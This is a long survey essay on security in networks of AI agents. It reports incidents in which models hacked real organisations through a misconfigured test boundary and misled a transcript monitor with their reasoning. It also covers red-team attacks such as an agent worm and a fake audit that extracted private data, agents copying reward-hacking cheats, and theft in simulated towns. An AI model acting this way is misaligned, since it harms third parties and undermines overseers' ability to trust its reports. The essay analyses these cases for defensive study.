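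Capabilities do not prevent every confusion either. Suppose the buyer's agent holds one permission to pay the manufacturer and another to pay the haulier when the lamps are loaded. A message that falsely reports the loading could lead the agent to pay the haulier too early, using a valid permission. Permissions to act also do little to protect secrets that an agent has to know. The buyer's agent needs the retailer's price limit to negotiate, and it can reveal the limit in an ordinary sentence.

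Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, which looks up what each program may do. They also define precisely when a program is free of confused deputy attacks, and relate this to *information-flow integrity*, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted results. A conventional program can meet that requirement by keeping the two apart. A language model reads the retailer's instructions and a stranger's product sheet as one stream of text, so it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that the sheet won't influence what the model does. Engineers can, however, keep the most important decisions, such as the choice of account, out of the model.

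### Whether zero trust suits large networks of agents

Hammond and colleagues suggest that it may fail to strike the balance between security and capability that large groups of agents need. They say this in a single sentence and support it with a 2021 paper, written before companies ran language models as agents, so the claim is better read as a conjecture than as a finding.

Simple arithmetic suggests why they might be right. Suppose, for illustration, that each check wrongly refuses 2% of honest requests, and a task that agents delegate from one to another has to pass 20 checks. If the errors are independent, an honest task has a 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, chance of passing them all, so about a third of honest tasks run into a refusal. Looser checks would let more honest tasks through, but also more attacks. An agent that is refused can ask a person, but people who have to rule on a third of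 all tasks will not have much time for each one.

*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), which proposes a blockchain-based zero trust framework, describes the problem similarly. Checking the skills that agents submit and acquire uses communication and computing power. Once agents start working together, designers have to balance security against both resource use and the quality of the work. Whether a good balance exists probably depends on the task. The bank can reasonably check every payment closely, but a group of agents drafting a sales brochure would gain little from the same treatment.

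*Agent-ZTA* (2026) tries to solve another problem with long chains of delegation. If an attacker takes over an agent after it has delegated work, the agents further down the chain keep their valid credentials and carry on with whatever it told them to do. *Agent-ZTA* therefore makes an agent's authorisation depend on the security state of the agents it is linked to by delegation, and reviews that authorisation as their state changes. Information from further down the chain can also affect the agents above. For example, if the helper that compares freight rates reports reading something malicious, the system can change how the buyer's agent may proceed with that part of the work.

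Here a message from one agent changes another's permissions, under rules that neither agent can alter. This is a clear example of interaction between agents providing protection within an external control. It has the weakness that Ye and Steinhardt found in their simulations, where agents filed false reports against competitors. A compromised helper could report an attack that never happened and delay the shipment. *Agent-ZTA* applies its restrictions to separate branches of the delegation, which should at least confine the delay to the freight booking.

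Other researchers would let AI agents make the access decisions. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) use several specialised agents to read the request and the relevant policies and give trust scores. An algorithm then combines the scores into a decision to allow or refuse. The system was right 95.0% of the time. A model can take account of circumstances that fixed rules don't cover, which might ease the trade-off that worries Hammond and colleagues. But one wrong decision in 20 is a lot when guarding payments, and an attacker would look for the kinds of request that the agents misjudge. A decision point that reads text can also become a confused deputy.

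### A boundary that was open by mistake

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which a boundary failed and there was little other protection behind it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three of them, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds the fourth. All four happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. In seven runs across four models, Claude gained access to the systems of real organisations.

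None of the models had to break out of anything. Each worked alone, unlike the cooperating agents in other incidents that summer, so we cannot tell from the runs whether other agents would have helped or made things worse.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they were willing to risk harm to finish the task and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

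One model, Claude Opus 4.7, did recognise that it had reached a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. This is the old perimeter reasoning, which treats being inside the boundary as permission. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with small changes to see what would have stopped the model. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unchanged replays, and in about 67% of replays with an added record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition in the model's instructions cut it to zero. Clear statements of what this model was allowed to do stopped it much more often than evidence about where it was. The result may not carry over to other models, or to cases where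 an attacker writes a false statement of permission.

Some protection remained after the boundary failed. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, although 15 real systems had installed it by then. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and the run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. All three controls were external, and two of them limited the harm without anyone noticing the problem.

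The models' own judgement was a less dependable safeguard. An internal research model stopped its attack after working out that its target was real, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. When the company later replayed the run from that point, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The attacked organisations did not provide much protection either. Anthropic reached two of the first three, and neither had detected the intrusion.

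Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. To measure what the models could do, it ran them without the safeguards against hacking used in its released products. Since April it had been strengthening its own systems with measures typical of zero trust, such as blocking outgoing traffic by default and making internal services verify each other's identity. That work had not covered the tests, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and to monitor each run so they can stop it.

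An agent's own account of events can mislead a monitor, even one that is outside the agent and that the agent cannot switch off. Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One of them, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the transcript included reasoning in which Mythos 5 insisted that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

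## Warnings and norms that spread among agents

In a network, another agent might have warned Anthropic's models that their targets were real. If agents repeat a warning often enough and come to expect one another to heed it, it becomes a **norm**, a shared expectation that agents follow and hold others to. In the lamp shipment, one norm might be that no agent acts on a changed account number until a person confirms it.

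Agents can form norms without an operator's help, so norms are an obvious candidate for protection that emerges from interaction. An agent can state a warning, other agents can repeat it, and agents can change their behaviour because of it. These are easy to confuse, but only the change in behaviour protects anyone. Even if every agent in the shipment agreed that changed account numbers are suspicious, the bank's agent might still pay the next false invoice.

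*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a case that shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent has changed its behaviour or only said it will. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to mislead a handful of agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. One researcher separately asked two of the agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the researcher was using the same series of requests to probe both their systems. Mira agreed and announced that it would stop complying with such requests from her.

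Doug warned Mira without being asked, and Mira accepted the warning. But Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files. An agent that starts a new session from its files can lose any lesson it did not write down, so it is unclear whether Mira would have refused the next request.

### Microsoft's network of a hundred agents

Microsoft Research reported something closer to a working norm in April 2026, after *red-teaming* its internal platform, or attacking it to find its weaknesses. Each agent acted for a person and ran on one of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. A timer activated the agents every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, send private messages, schedule meetings, transfer money and trade in a marketplace. By the time of the tests, they had accumulated weeks of conversations. Besides the votes and the delay between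 posts, the operator limited how much agents could use their tools.

One of the attacks was an **agent worm**, a message that makes each agent receiving it act for the attacker and pass the message on. The researchers disguised it as a relay game in which each player had to look up its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. The worm reached all six agents in the test group, and all six gave up the data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, using over 100 language model calls at the owners' expense. It stopped only when the agents reached the operator's limits on their actions.

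In another attack, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting a made-up warning that a second agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of the comments. Some agents invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes for it.

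The researchers also registered three accounts with official-sounding names, which contacted agents about a fictitious audit and each named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One described its private conversations with five other agents, and another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. In the last attack, the attacker used an intermediary agent without contacting the target. It told the intermediary that the intermediary was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup. Over five messages, the intermediary obtained and passed on the medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation of the target's owner.

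During these attacks, a few agents became more cautious. One had only a general instruction to protect its owner's private data, but it began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. According to Microsoft Research, some new agents adopted the norm before they had encountered an attack.

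In this account, agents stated a warning, repeated it and acted on it. But Microsoft Research does not report how many agents refused, or how often the attacks succeeded before and after the manifesto. There was also no control group of similar agents that faced the same attacks without having seen the manifesto, so other explanations are possible. Some agents may have refused because of their training and borrowed the manifesto's wording to explain why. Others may have recognised a particular attack from discussions on the forum, which would help against that attack but not against a new one. Some refusals could also have been due to chance, since a language model does not always answer the same request in the same way. Running two copies of the platform, one with the manifesto and one without, would have done much to settle the question.

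Even if the norm did work, an attacker could try something it doesn't describe. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining tactics, many of them absurd, and tested them on an agent that was selling coffee beans and valued each bean at $4. In 1,000 negotiations without such tactics, two GPT-5 agents always settled on a price that benefited both. With the tactics, the seller sometimes sold at a loss. Agents gave way, for instance, to a buyer who claimed that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" capped the price at $2. The agents had no shared norms, so the experiment does not show that norms fail, but it suggests that a norm based on past attacks may be of little use against one that nobody thought to warn about.

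### Cautious replies on Moltbook

Microsoft's agents were on a private platform. Moltbook, a public forum intended only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and gave researchers far more material. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a user's files, tools and messaging accounts.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents and found "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of the posts. These posts drew cautionary or discouraging comments more often than other posts did, and the paper concludes that agents regulate one another selectively without human oversight.

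The method is a weak basis for that conclusion. A post counted as action-inducing if it contained any item from a list that included "do", "use", "run", "should" and "how to", so a post asking "should we call this a society?" would qualify. A comment counted as enforcing a norm if it contained phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this", so a keyword match could also pick up a comment that called something "not risky at all". The topic of a thread could produce much of the pattern by itself. A post on how to run a security check is likely to contain words from the first list, and replies about security are likely to contain words from the second, even if nobody objects to anything.

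The paper acknowledges that it has no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction, or decided not to after reading a warning. Its evidence is limited to what agents wrote, and even there, more comments endorsed a post than cautioned against it.

Later work partly supports the finding. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reacted when posts for a token-trading scheme flooded the forum. On 9 February, the scheme accounted for more than 356,000 posts, or 96% of that day's total. In communities unrelated to trading, 886 posts discussed the scheme, and 305 of these complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the flood had not reached. These complaints are better evidence of a norm than a keyword match, because the agents were objecting to a particular kind of conduct. But nearly 600,000 posts for the scheme appeared over the month, and the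 study did not measure whether the objections deterred anyone.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that warnings and norms spread among the agents on a forum. Across 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, so most would not have seen a warning there. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote, and almost no replies disagreed with the post they answered. Complaints about spam in general may have been more common than objections addressed to a particular agent. The forum also exposed passwords and other credentials, and nobody removed them.

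The agents' conduct did change in response to the platform's own instructions. Moltbook's agents regularly download a checklist from the operator and follow it step by step. Their behaviour changed at once when the operator introduced posting limits and content filters. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until the operator added it to the checklist. The operator could establish a habit across the forum, which the agents' own complaints apparently could not do.

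Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents' posts changed in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. They found very little change, a pattern they call "interaction without influence", though they did not look for changes related to security. Feng and colleagues, however, found that popular agents posted more after one of their posts did well. Agents may therefore write more in response to approval, yet learn little from each other about what to write. Neither result shows that agents on Moltbook became safer by talking to each other.

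It is also unclear how many of the warnings came from agents. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* assumes that agents wrote all the content. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested this using the gaps between posts. An agent left to itself wakes on a timer, so it should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their average length. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human involvement (above 1.0). The rest were unclear.

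Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% were irregular. Timing is indirect evidence, since an owner may tell an agent to post without telling it what to write. But if a person typed or requested a warning, the protection it gave did not emerge from interaction among agents.

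*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) adds that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and personality, and that people can post through agents' accounts. An agent's apparent caution may therefore come from its owner. The study classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious (this figure is unrelated to the 18.4% above). About 1.5% of all posts were explicitly malicious, such as those with instructions for stealing credentials or running hostile commands. Harmful posts often appeared in ordinary technical discussions, so any norms the agents had formed in the first two and a half weeks had not eliminated them.

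Li found that four accounts had produced about 32% of all comments, often within a second of each other. This abuse nearly disappeared after the platform intervened, and the accounts' share fell to 0.5%.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from everything else that happens on a forum. Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, and recorded the design and predictions of each before it began. *Reward hacking* means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

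Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the test or by reporting the test as faulty, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer.

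Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid kept the code the same, changed only how the record labelled it, and found that the label mattered. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. With one added line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A cheat seems to spread partly because acceptance looks like permission, and partly because the code, which stays visible after a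 rejection, shows other agents how to pass.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels, and one agent in each network was a planted cheater. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Apart from the planted cheater, Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, though the results agree.

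The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When agents met a new problem in the same conversation as an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. But when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so bad lessons, like Mira's good one, can disappear when the conversation ends.

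Vaid then tested whether honest agents could stop the cheating by posting a warning that named the faulty test and the rule.

| Setting | Cheated without a warning | Cheated after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Team, unlabelled cheat, warning in the team chat | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| Six teammates' work, one unlabelled cheat, warning in the team chat | 61 of 80 | 12 of 80 (2 of 80 after two warnings) |
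| Team, accepted cheat, note in the shared record | 81 of 84 | 78 of 84 |
| Network of 256, unlabelled cheats, after three rounds | 30% | 12% |

Warnings can change agents' behaviour, sometimes greatly. The evidence comes from comparing agents that saw a warning with similar agents that did not, and counting what they did. The Microsoft and Moltbook studies lack this kind of evidence.

Warnings from peers worked much less well once the automatic check had approved the cheat. In an experiment that used the same warning throughout, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was labeled "accepted". The agents evidently gave more weight to the system's approval than to a peer's warning. Warnings helped when sent as chat messages but did almost nothing as notes in the record.

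The experiments do not show that protective norms arise by themselves. Vaid planted the honest agents and prompted them to write the warnings. The rule was in every agent's instructions from the start, so a warning only had to remind agents of it. The experiments also included no attacker posting false warnings, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, has some commercial interest in the subject through a stake in a start-up that simulates companies with many agents, though the results do not obviously favour a product.

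One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But according to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Training can apparently make an agent resistant to bad examples, but neither the agent's developer nor good results in one setting guarantee that resistance.

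### Peaceful agents in mixed company

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* (May 2026) raised the same concern in a longer experiment. The company ran five simulated towns for about two weeks, each with ten agents that had to earn energy to survive. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents' tools let them break some of these rules. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed models from different developers.

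In the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, nobody committed a crime and all ten agents survived. In the mixed-model town, Sonnet 4.6 agents turned to theft and intimidation. That town had 352 crimes before the count levelled off, by which time seven of its ten agents had died. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers.

The simulation cannot distinguish this from simpler explanations. An agent whose neighbours rob it may start stealing to survive, without having come to see theft as normal. The company says that it ran each town several times with similar overall results, but its figures come from one run, and it says it draws no causal conclusions about the models. It also builds software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how customers see these risks. It ends its article by calling for "formally verified safety architectures",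 which use mathematical proof to guarantee limits on what agents can do, but it did not test such an architecture in the simulation.

The agents in the peaceful town voted on 58 proposals, and 98% of their votes were in favour, which makes the town's good record less reassuring. A tendency to go along with neighbours may keep the peace when the neighbours are peaceful, but it may also lead agents to follow neighbours who behave badly.

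### What decides which norms prevail

Good and bad norms seem to spread in the same way. An agent reads what others have written or done, and this affects what it does next. Nothing in the messages themselves shows that Microsoft's privacy manifesto was helpful and the smear against an innocent agent was harmful, and the agents that read the smear took it as a security warning.

Shapira and colleagues found it encouraging that Doug warned Mira, but they also saw a risk in such warnings. One of them therefore impersonated the owner of another agent, Ash, and told Ash that a dangerous man was threatening the owner and others. Ash sent the false alarm to its full mailing list and tried to post it on Moltbook. In a separate test, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for a chat server, kept in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added harmful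 rules, including a list of members to expel. Ash removed people from the server based on that list and shared the document with other agents without being asked.

Good and bad norms that spread by the same route do not necessarily spread equally easily. In Vaid's task, cheating had a large advantage because agents could see that it worked and that honest code failed. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, while those that saw an empty record never cheated. Unexplained good conduct therefore slightly increased cheating, and the honest agents' example could help only if they said why they were failing.

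Real networks may often have this problem. When the buyer's agent holds back a suspicious payment, the other companies see only a late payment. An agent that pays without checking looks prompt and reliable until something goes wrong. If a freight platform ranked agents by punctuality, it would present the careless ones as examples for the rest to follow. Hu and colleagues found a similar effect in coding systems, where reward hacking could lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheated. The cheating could also persist when a system combined several agents' answers.

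Which norm prevails thus depends a good deal on what the network displays as success. In Vaid's experiments, that was set from outside the interaction: the operator's faulty test approved the cheat, and agents could see the approval in the shared record. This complicates the claim that security must be supplied from outside, because agents learned to produce bad work from a control meant to catch it. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before that happens. With an accurate check, agents would be able to see honest work succeed.

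The results fit the conditional claim best. Warnings from peers greatly reduced cheating when agents already had a clear rule and no official approval contradicted it. The strong claim has less support. Microsoft's agents may have formed a protective norm with little prompting, but they ran on models with safety training, and nobody measured how much the norm protected them.

Agents also need to know which warnings to believe, since a dishonest agent can send false ones. Asking other agents may not help, as another of Shapira and colleagues' tests showed. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from an unfamiliar address, claimed to be their owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on Discord, the chat service they all used. Both agents correctly judged the email to be a trick and congratulated each other on spotting it, but they had confirmed it by asking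 the Discord account whether it was genuine. An impostor controlling that account would have given the same answer, and the two agents would have agreed just as readily.

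## Protection that spreads like immunity

A warning protects only the agents that believe it, so some researchers have tried to build a defence that spreads between agents like an infection, without having to persuade them. Agents would pick it up from one another during ordinary conversations until an attack had no agents left to take over.

The idea comes from epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread. An agent is *infected* if something it has received, such as a message or an image, makes it act for an attacker and pass the item on. It *recovers* when it stops doing so. The infection lies in what the agent reads and remembers, so the underlying model stays the same.

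### When an outbreak lasts and when it ends

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, study agents that chat in pairs. In each round, half the agents ask a question and the other half answer, and an infection can pass only from the asker to the answerer. The researchers take over an equation from earlier work on such attacks:

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

*t* is time in rounds, and *r* is the share of agents infected, so dr/dt is how fast that share changes. β is the probability that an infected asker infects the agent that answers it, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The first term is the rate of new infections. To catch the infection, an agent must be healthy (a share 1 − r), be answering (half) and have an infected partner (r), and the infection must take hold (β). The second term is the rate of recoveries.

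Suppose β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The infected share r stops changing when new infections equal recoveries, which means 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.1, or r = 0.75. Individual agents keep recovering and catching the infection again, but the share stays at 75%. In general, it settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

If defenders halve β to 0.4, the infection settles at 50% of agents. It also spreads more slowly, taking about 41 rounds instead of about 15 to reach half its final level when one agent in 128 starts infected. If they leave β at 0.8 but raise γ to 0.5, the outbreak ends, because each infected agent causes at most 0.4 new infections per round and has a 0.5 chance of recovering. The threshold is β = 2γ. The final level depends only on the ratio of β to γ, so cutting β to a fifth would end the outbreak, as would multiplying γ by five.

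Immune agents also protect vulnerable ones. If 80% of agents cannot catch the infection, each infected agent causes at most 0.08 new infections per round, fewer than the 0.1 recoveries, so the outbreak dies out even though the other 20% are still vulnerable. This is **herd immunity**, the protection that vulnerable members of a group get when too few others can pass an infection on. With these numbers, it begins when 75% of agents are immune. Herd immunity is emergent because no agent has it alone, but each agent's immunity may still come from outside, for instance from an update its owner installs.

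The equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, but many networks have hubs. For example, a freight platform's agent might be the hub for 100 hauliers' agents that talk to nobody else. Suppose an infected agent infects each of its contacts with probability 0.2 before it recovers. An infected haulier's agent has a 0.2 chance of infecting the hub, and an infected hub infects 20 hauliers' agents on average. Each infected haulier's agent therefore leads to an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 more, and the outbreak grows.

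Agents in this network average about two contacts each. If they formed a ring instead, with exactly two contacts each, an infected agent would infect at most 0.4 others and the outbreak would die out. To grow in the ring, the infection would need a probability above 0.5 per contact, but with the hub it needs only 0.1. Hubs therefore lower the threshold for an outbreak. They also give defenders an obvious place to start, since making this hub immune would stop the spread.

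### An infection that someone can redesign

Biological viruses mutate at random, whereas an attacker can study a defence and rewrite the attack to get past it. Suppose better training lowers β from 0.8 to 0.15, which ends the outbreak. If the attacker then finds wording that the training doesn't cover, β may return to 0.8 and the infection may again reach 75% of agents. β and γ therefore describe one attack against one defence, and both may be different for the next attack.

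Agents are also more alike than people are, since thousands may run on one model and share its weaknesses. Recovery may not make them immune, either. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes an epidemic model in which a recovered agent can catch the same infection again. Defenders do have some advantages over doctors, such as being able to restore an agent to an earlier state.

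An outbreak may start without an attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues consider agents that start to misbehave by accident and are then copied by others. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such misbehaviour, a network that makes 10,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one start. Defenders of a large network therefore cannot count on preventing every first case of misbehaviour, and limiting outbreaks depends a lot on how readily agents copy each other's misbehaviour.

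The researchers tested this by giving agents 20 tasks that another agent appeared to have left half finished, with a forbidden action as the next step. Across four AI systems, the agents took that action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. The rate was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the action directly. An agent that almost never misbehaves on its own can therefore be easy to infect. But the researchers used a modified model to write the half-finished work and tested one handover at a time, so the results do not show an infection spreading through a network.

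### A cure that travels with the infection

Wu and colleagues named their defence after cowpox, a mild disease that once protected people against smallpox. In their simulation, each agent keeps an album of about ten images and a short chat history. Before asking a question, the agent uses a scoring program to find the image that best matches its recent conversation, then sends that image to its partner, which saves a copy. The attack uses an altered image that makes the model produce harmful text. This image scores higher than ordinary ones, so agents keep passing it on.

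The defender controls only a few agents, called Cowpox agents. They chat like the others, but a language model checks their answers for harmful content. When it finds some, the Cowpox agent takes the image that led to the answer and produces a harmless image that scores slightly higher in conversations of that kind, either by altering the harmful image or by starting from an ordinary one. It then replaces the harmful image in its album with this "cure" and carries on chatting.

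An infected agent that receives the cure has both the infectious image and the cure in its album, but now retrieves the cure. It also passes the cure on, so agents the defender does not control do most of the spreading. Healthy agents that receive the cure are immune until it drops out of their albums.

The checker does not have to be very accurate, because Cowpox agents usually encounter the same harmful image several times and can catch it later if they miss it at first. In tests, the checker was right 84.7% of the time when given one answer and 89.1% when given three.

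For the cure to win, it must convert agents faster than the infection does. Let ε be the probability that a cured asker converts an infected answerer, and η the probability that an infected asker converts a cured one back. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually disappears if ε > η. Writing *c* for the cured share of agents, their equation for its growth is

dc/dt = [εc(1 − c) − ηrc]/2

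The first part covers agents that become cured, whether they were healthy or infected, and the second part covers cured agents that become infected. The cured and infected shares cannot add up to more than 1, so r is at most 1 − c. If ε is larger than η, the gains therefore exceed the losses whenever c is between 0 and 1, and the cured share rises until every agent is cured. For example, with 10% of agents cured, 75% infected, ε = 0.6 and η = 0.2, the cured share grows by about two percentage points per round, but it would shrink if the two probabilities were swapped.

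The proof assumes that agents pair up at random and that there are enough of them for chance to average out. It also assumes unlimited chat histories, so infected agents never recover by themselves and cured agents never forget the cure. The cure is assumed to convert healthy and infected agents equally easily. Both probabilities stay fixed, which rules out an attacker who improves the harmful image. The proof gives no limit on how many agents become infected before the cure wins.

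This number can be large. Wu and colleagues ran 128 agents for 64 rounds, with four under the defender's control, against four versions of the attack. By round 50, 0–3% of agents were infected, compared with 94–99% without the cure. But at the peak of the outbreak, 55–78% were infected at once, and by round 32, 84–92% had been infected at some point. Increasing the number of Cowpox agents from four to 16 lowered the peak to about 40%. Late recovery may be good enough for a chat network, where the harmful talk stops once the agents are cured. It would be little help to the retailer in the lamp shipment, because the bank's agent needs to be infected only long enough to make one payment.

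All the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small 2023 model that handles text and images, and played characters such as a fashion-loving mouse. The results may not carry over to today's much larger models, which also use other kinds of memory. Another test with two models and two scoring programs gave similar results, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one environment.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapts to the defence. The attacker took the cure, made a stronger harmful image from it and released that image in round 65. The second outbreak peaked well below the first. Wu and colleagues argue that defenders have a lasting advantage, because the attacker's image has to cause harm as well as score highly, while the cure only has to score highly. This is a good reason to think that a cure exists for each new attack, but the defender also has to find it in time,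 and a Cowpox agent starts looking only when its checker detects a problem. The attacker in this test improved the image's score but didn't try to make the harmful answers look innocent to the checker.

The experiment supports the conditional claim. Through interaction, the cure spread from the four Cowpox agents to nearly all of the 124 agents that the defender had no control over. Without interaction, the four could have cleaned only themselves. But the defender supplied the checker, the method for making cures and the agents that used them. The equation shows why this was necessary. When c is 0, dc/dt is also 0, so a cure that nobody introduces never spreads, however good it would be. An experiment would support the strong claim only if ordinary agents discovered a cure themselves.

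### Successors that spread nothing

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object that a spreading cure only suppresses an infection, since the harmful image can stay in an agent's album with a lower score. The cure also makes agents more alike because they all keep retrieving the same image. Wu and colleagues had already noticed this and warned that conversations could become monotonous.

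Ma and colleagues propose instead that each agent check itself before it talks to anyone. The agent simulates its next few conversations using several invented personalities. In a healthy agent, these personalities choose different images and say different things, but in an infected agent they keep returning to the same image and the same harmful message. An agent that finds signs of a recent infection restores an earlier version of its album. If the infection is older, it splits the album in half, tests each half, and repeats the process until it finds and deletes the harmful image.

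More than 95% of agents became infected at some point without a defence, compared with fewer than 5.47% with the self-checks. This result is far better than Cowpox's in a similar simulation. The self-checks also rely less on interaction, since agents pass nothing protective to one another. But someone has to install the check on every agent, whereas Cowpox required control of only 3% of them. The simulated conversations also use computing power. The four companies in the lamp shipment would all have to agree to run the check, and the network would still be exposed if one of them ran it badly.

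*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) relies on an observer outside the conversation, a trained detector that reads all messages and distinguishes attacker-controlled agents from the agents they have misled. In their tests, misled agents kept spreading harm after the defence had dealt with the attackers, so INFA-Guard replaces the attacking agents with copies of trustworthy ones and also edits the misled agents' replies.

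This lowered the attacks' success rate by 33% on average. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate fell from 67.5% to 2.1% for attacks through tools, but only from 59.3% to 23.3% for attempts to talk agents into wrong answers on common-sense questions. Such a system needs an operator who can read every message and replace any agent, and the lamp shipment has none.

### Vaccinating an agent's memory

A false memory can also serve as a vaccine. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one of them a message meant to cause an explosion, and the agents often passed the request on in their own words. As a defence, the researchers gave every agent a false first memory of safely handling a different malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger. In the passive version of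 this memory, the agent only refused the request, while in the active version it also warned the others.

The researchers compared these vaccines with safety instructions, which also came in a passive version (beware of suspicious messages) and an active one (beware of them and try to stop them from spreading). In a separate test, they measured how often agents still accepted unusual but harmless requests. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models, all since replaced by newer ones.

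| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

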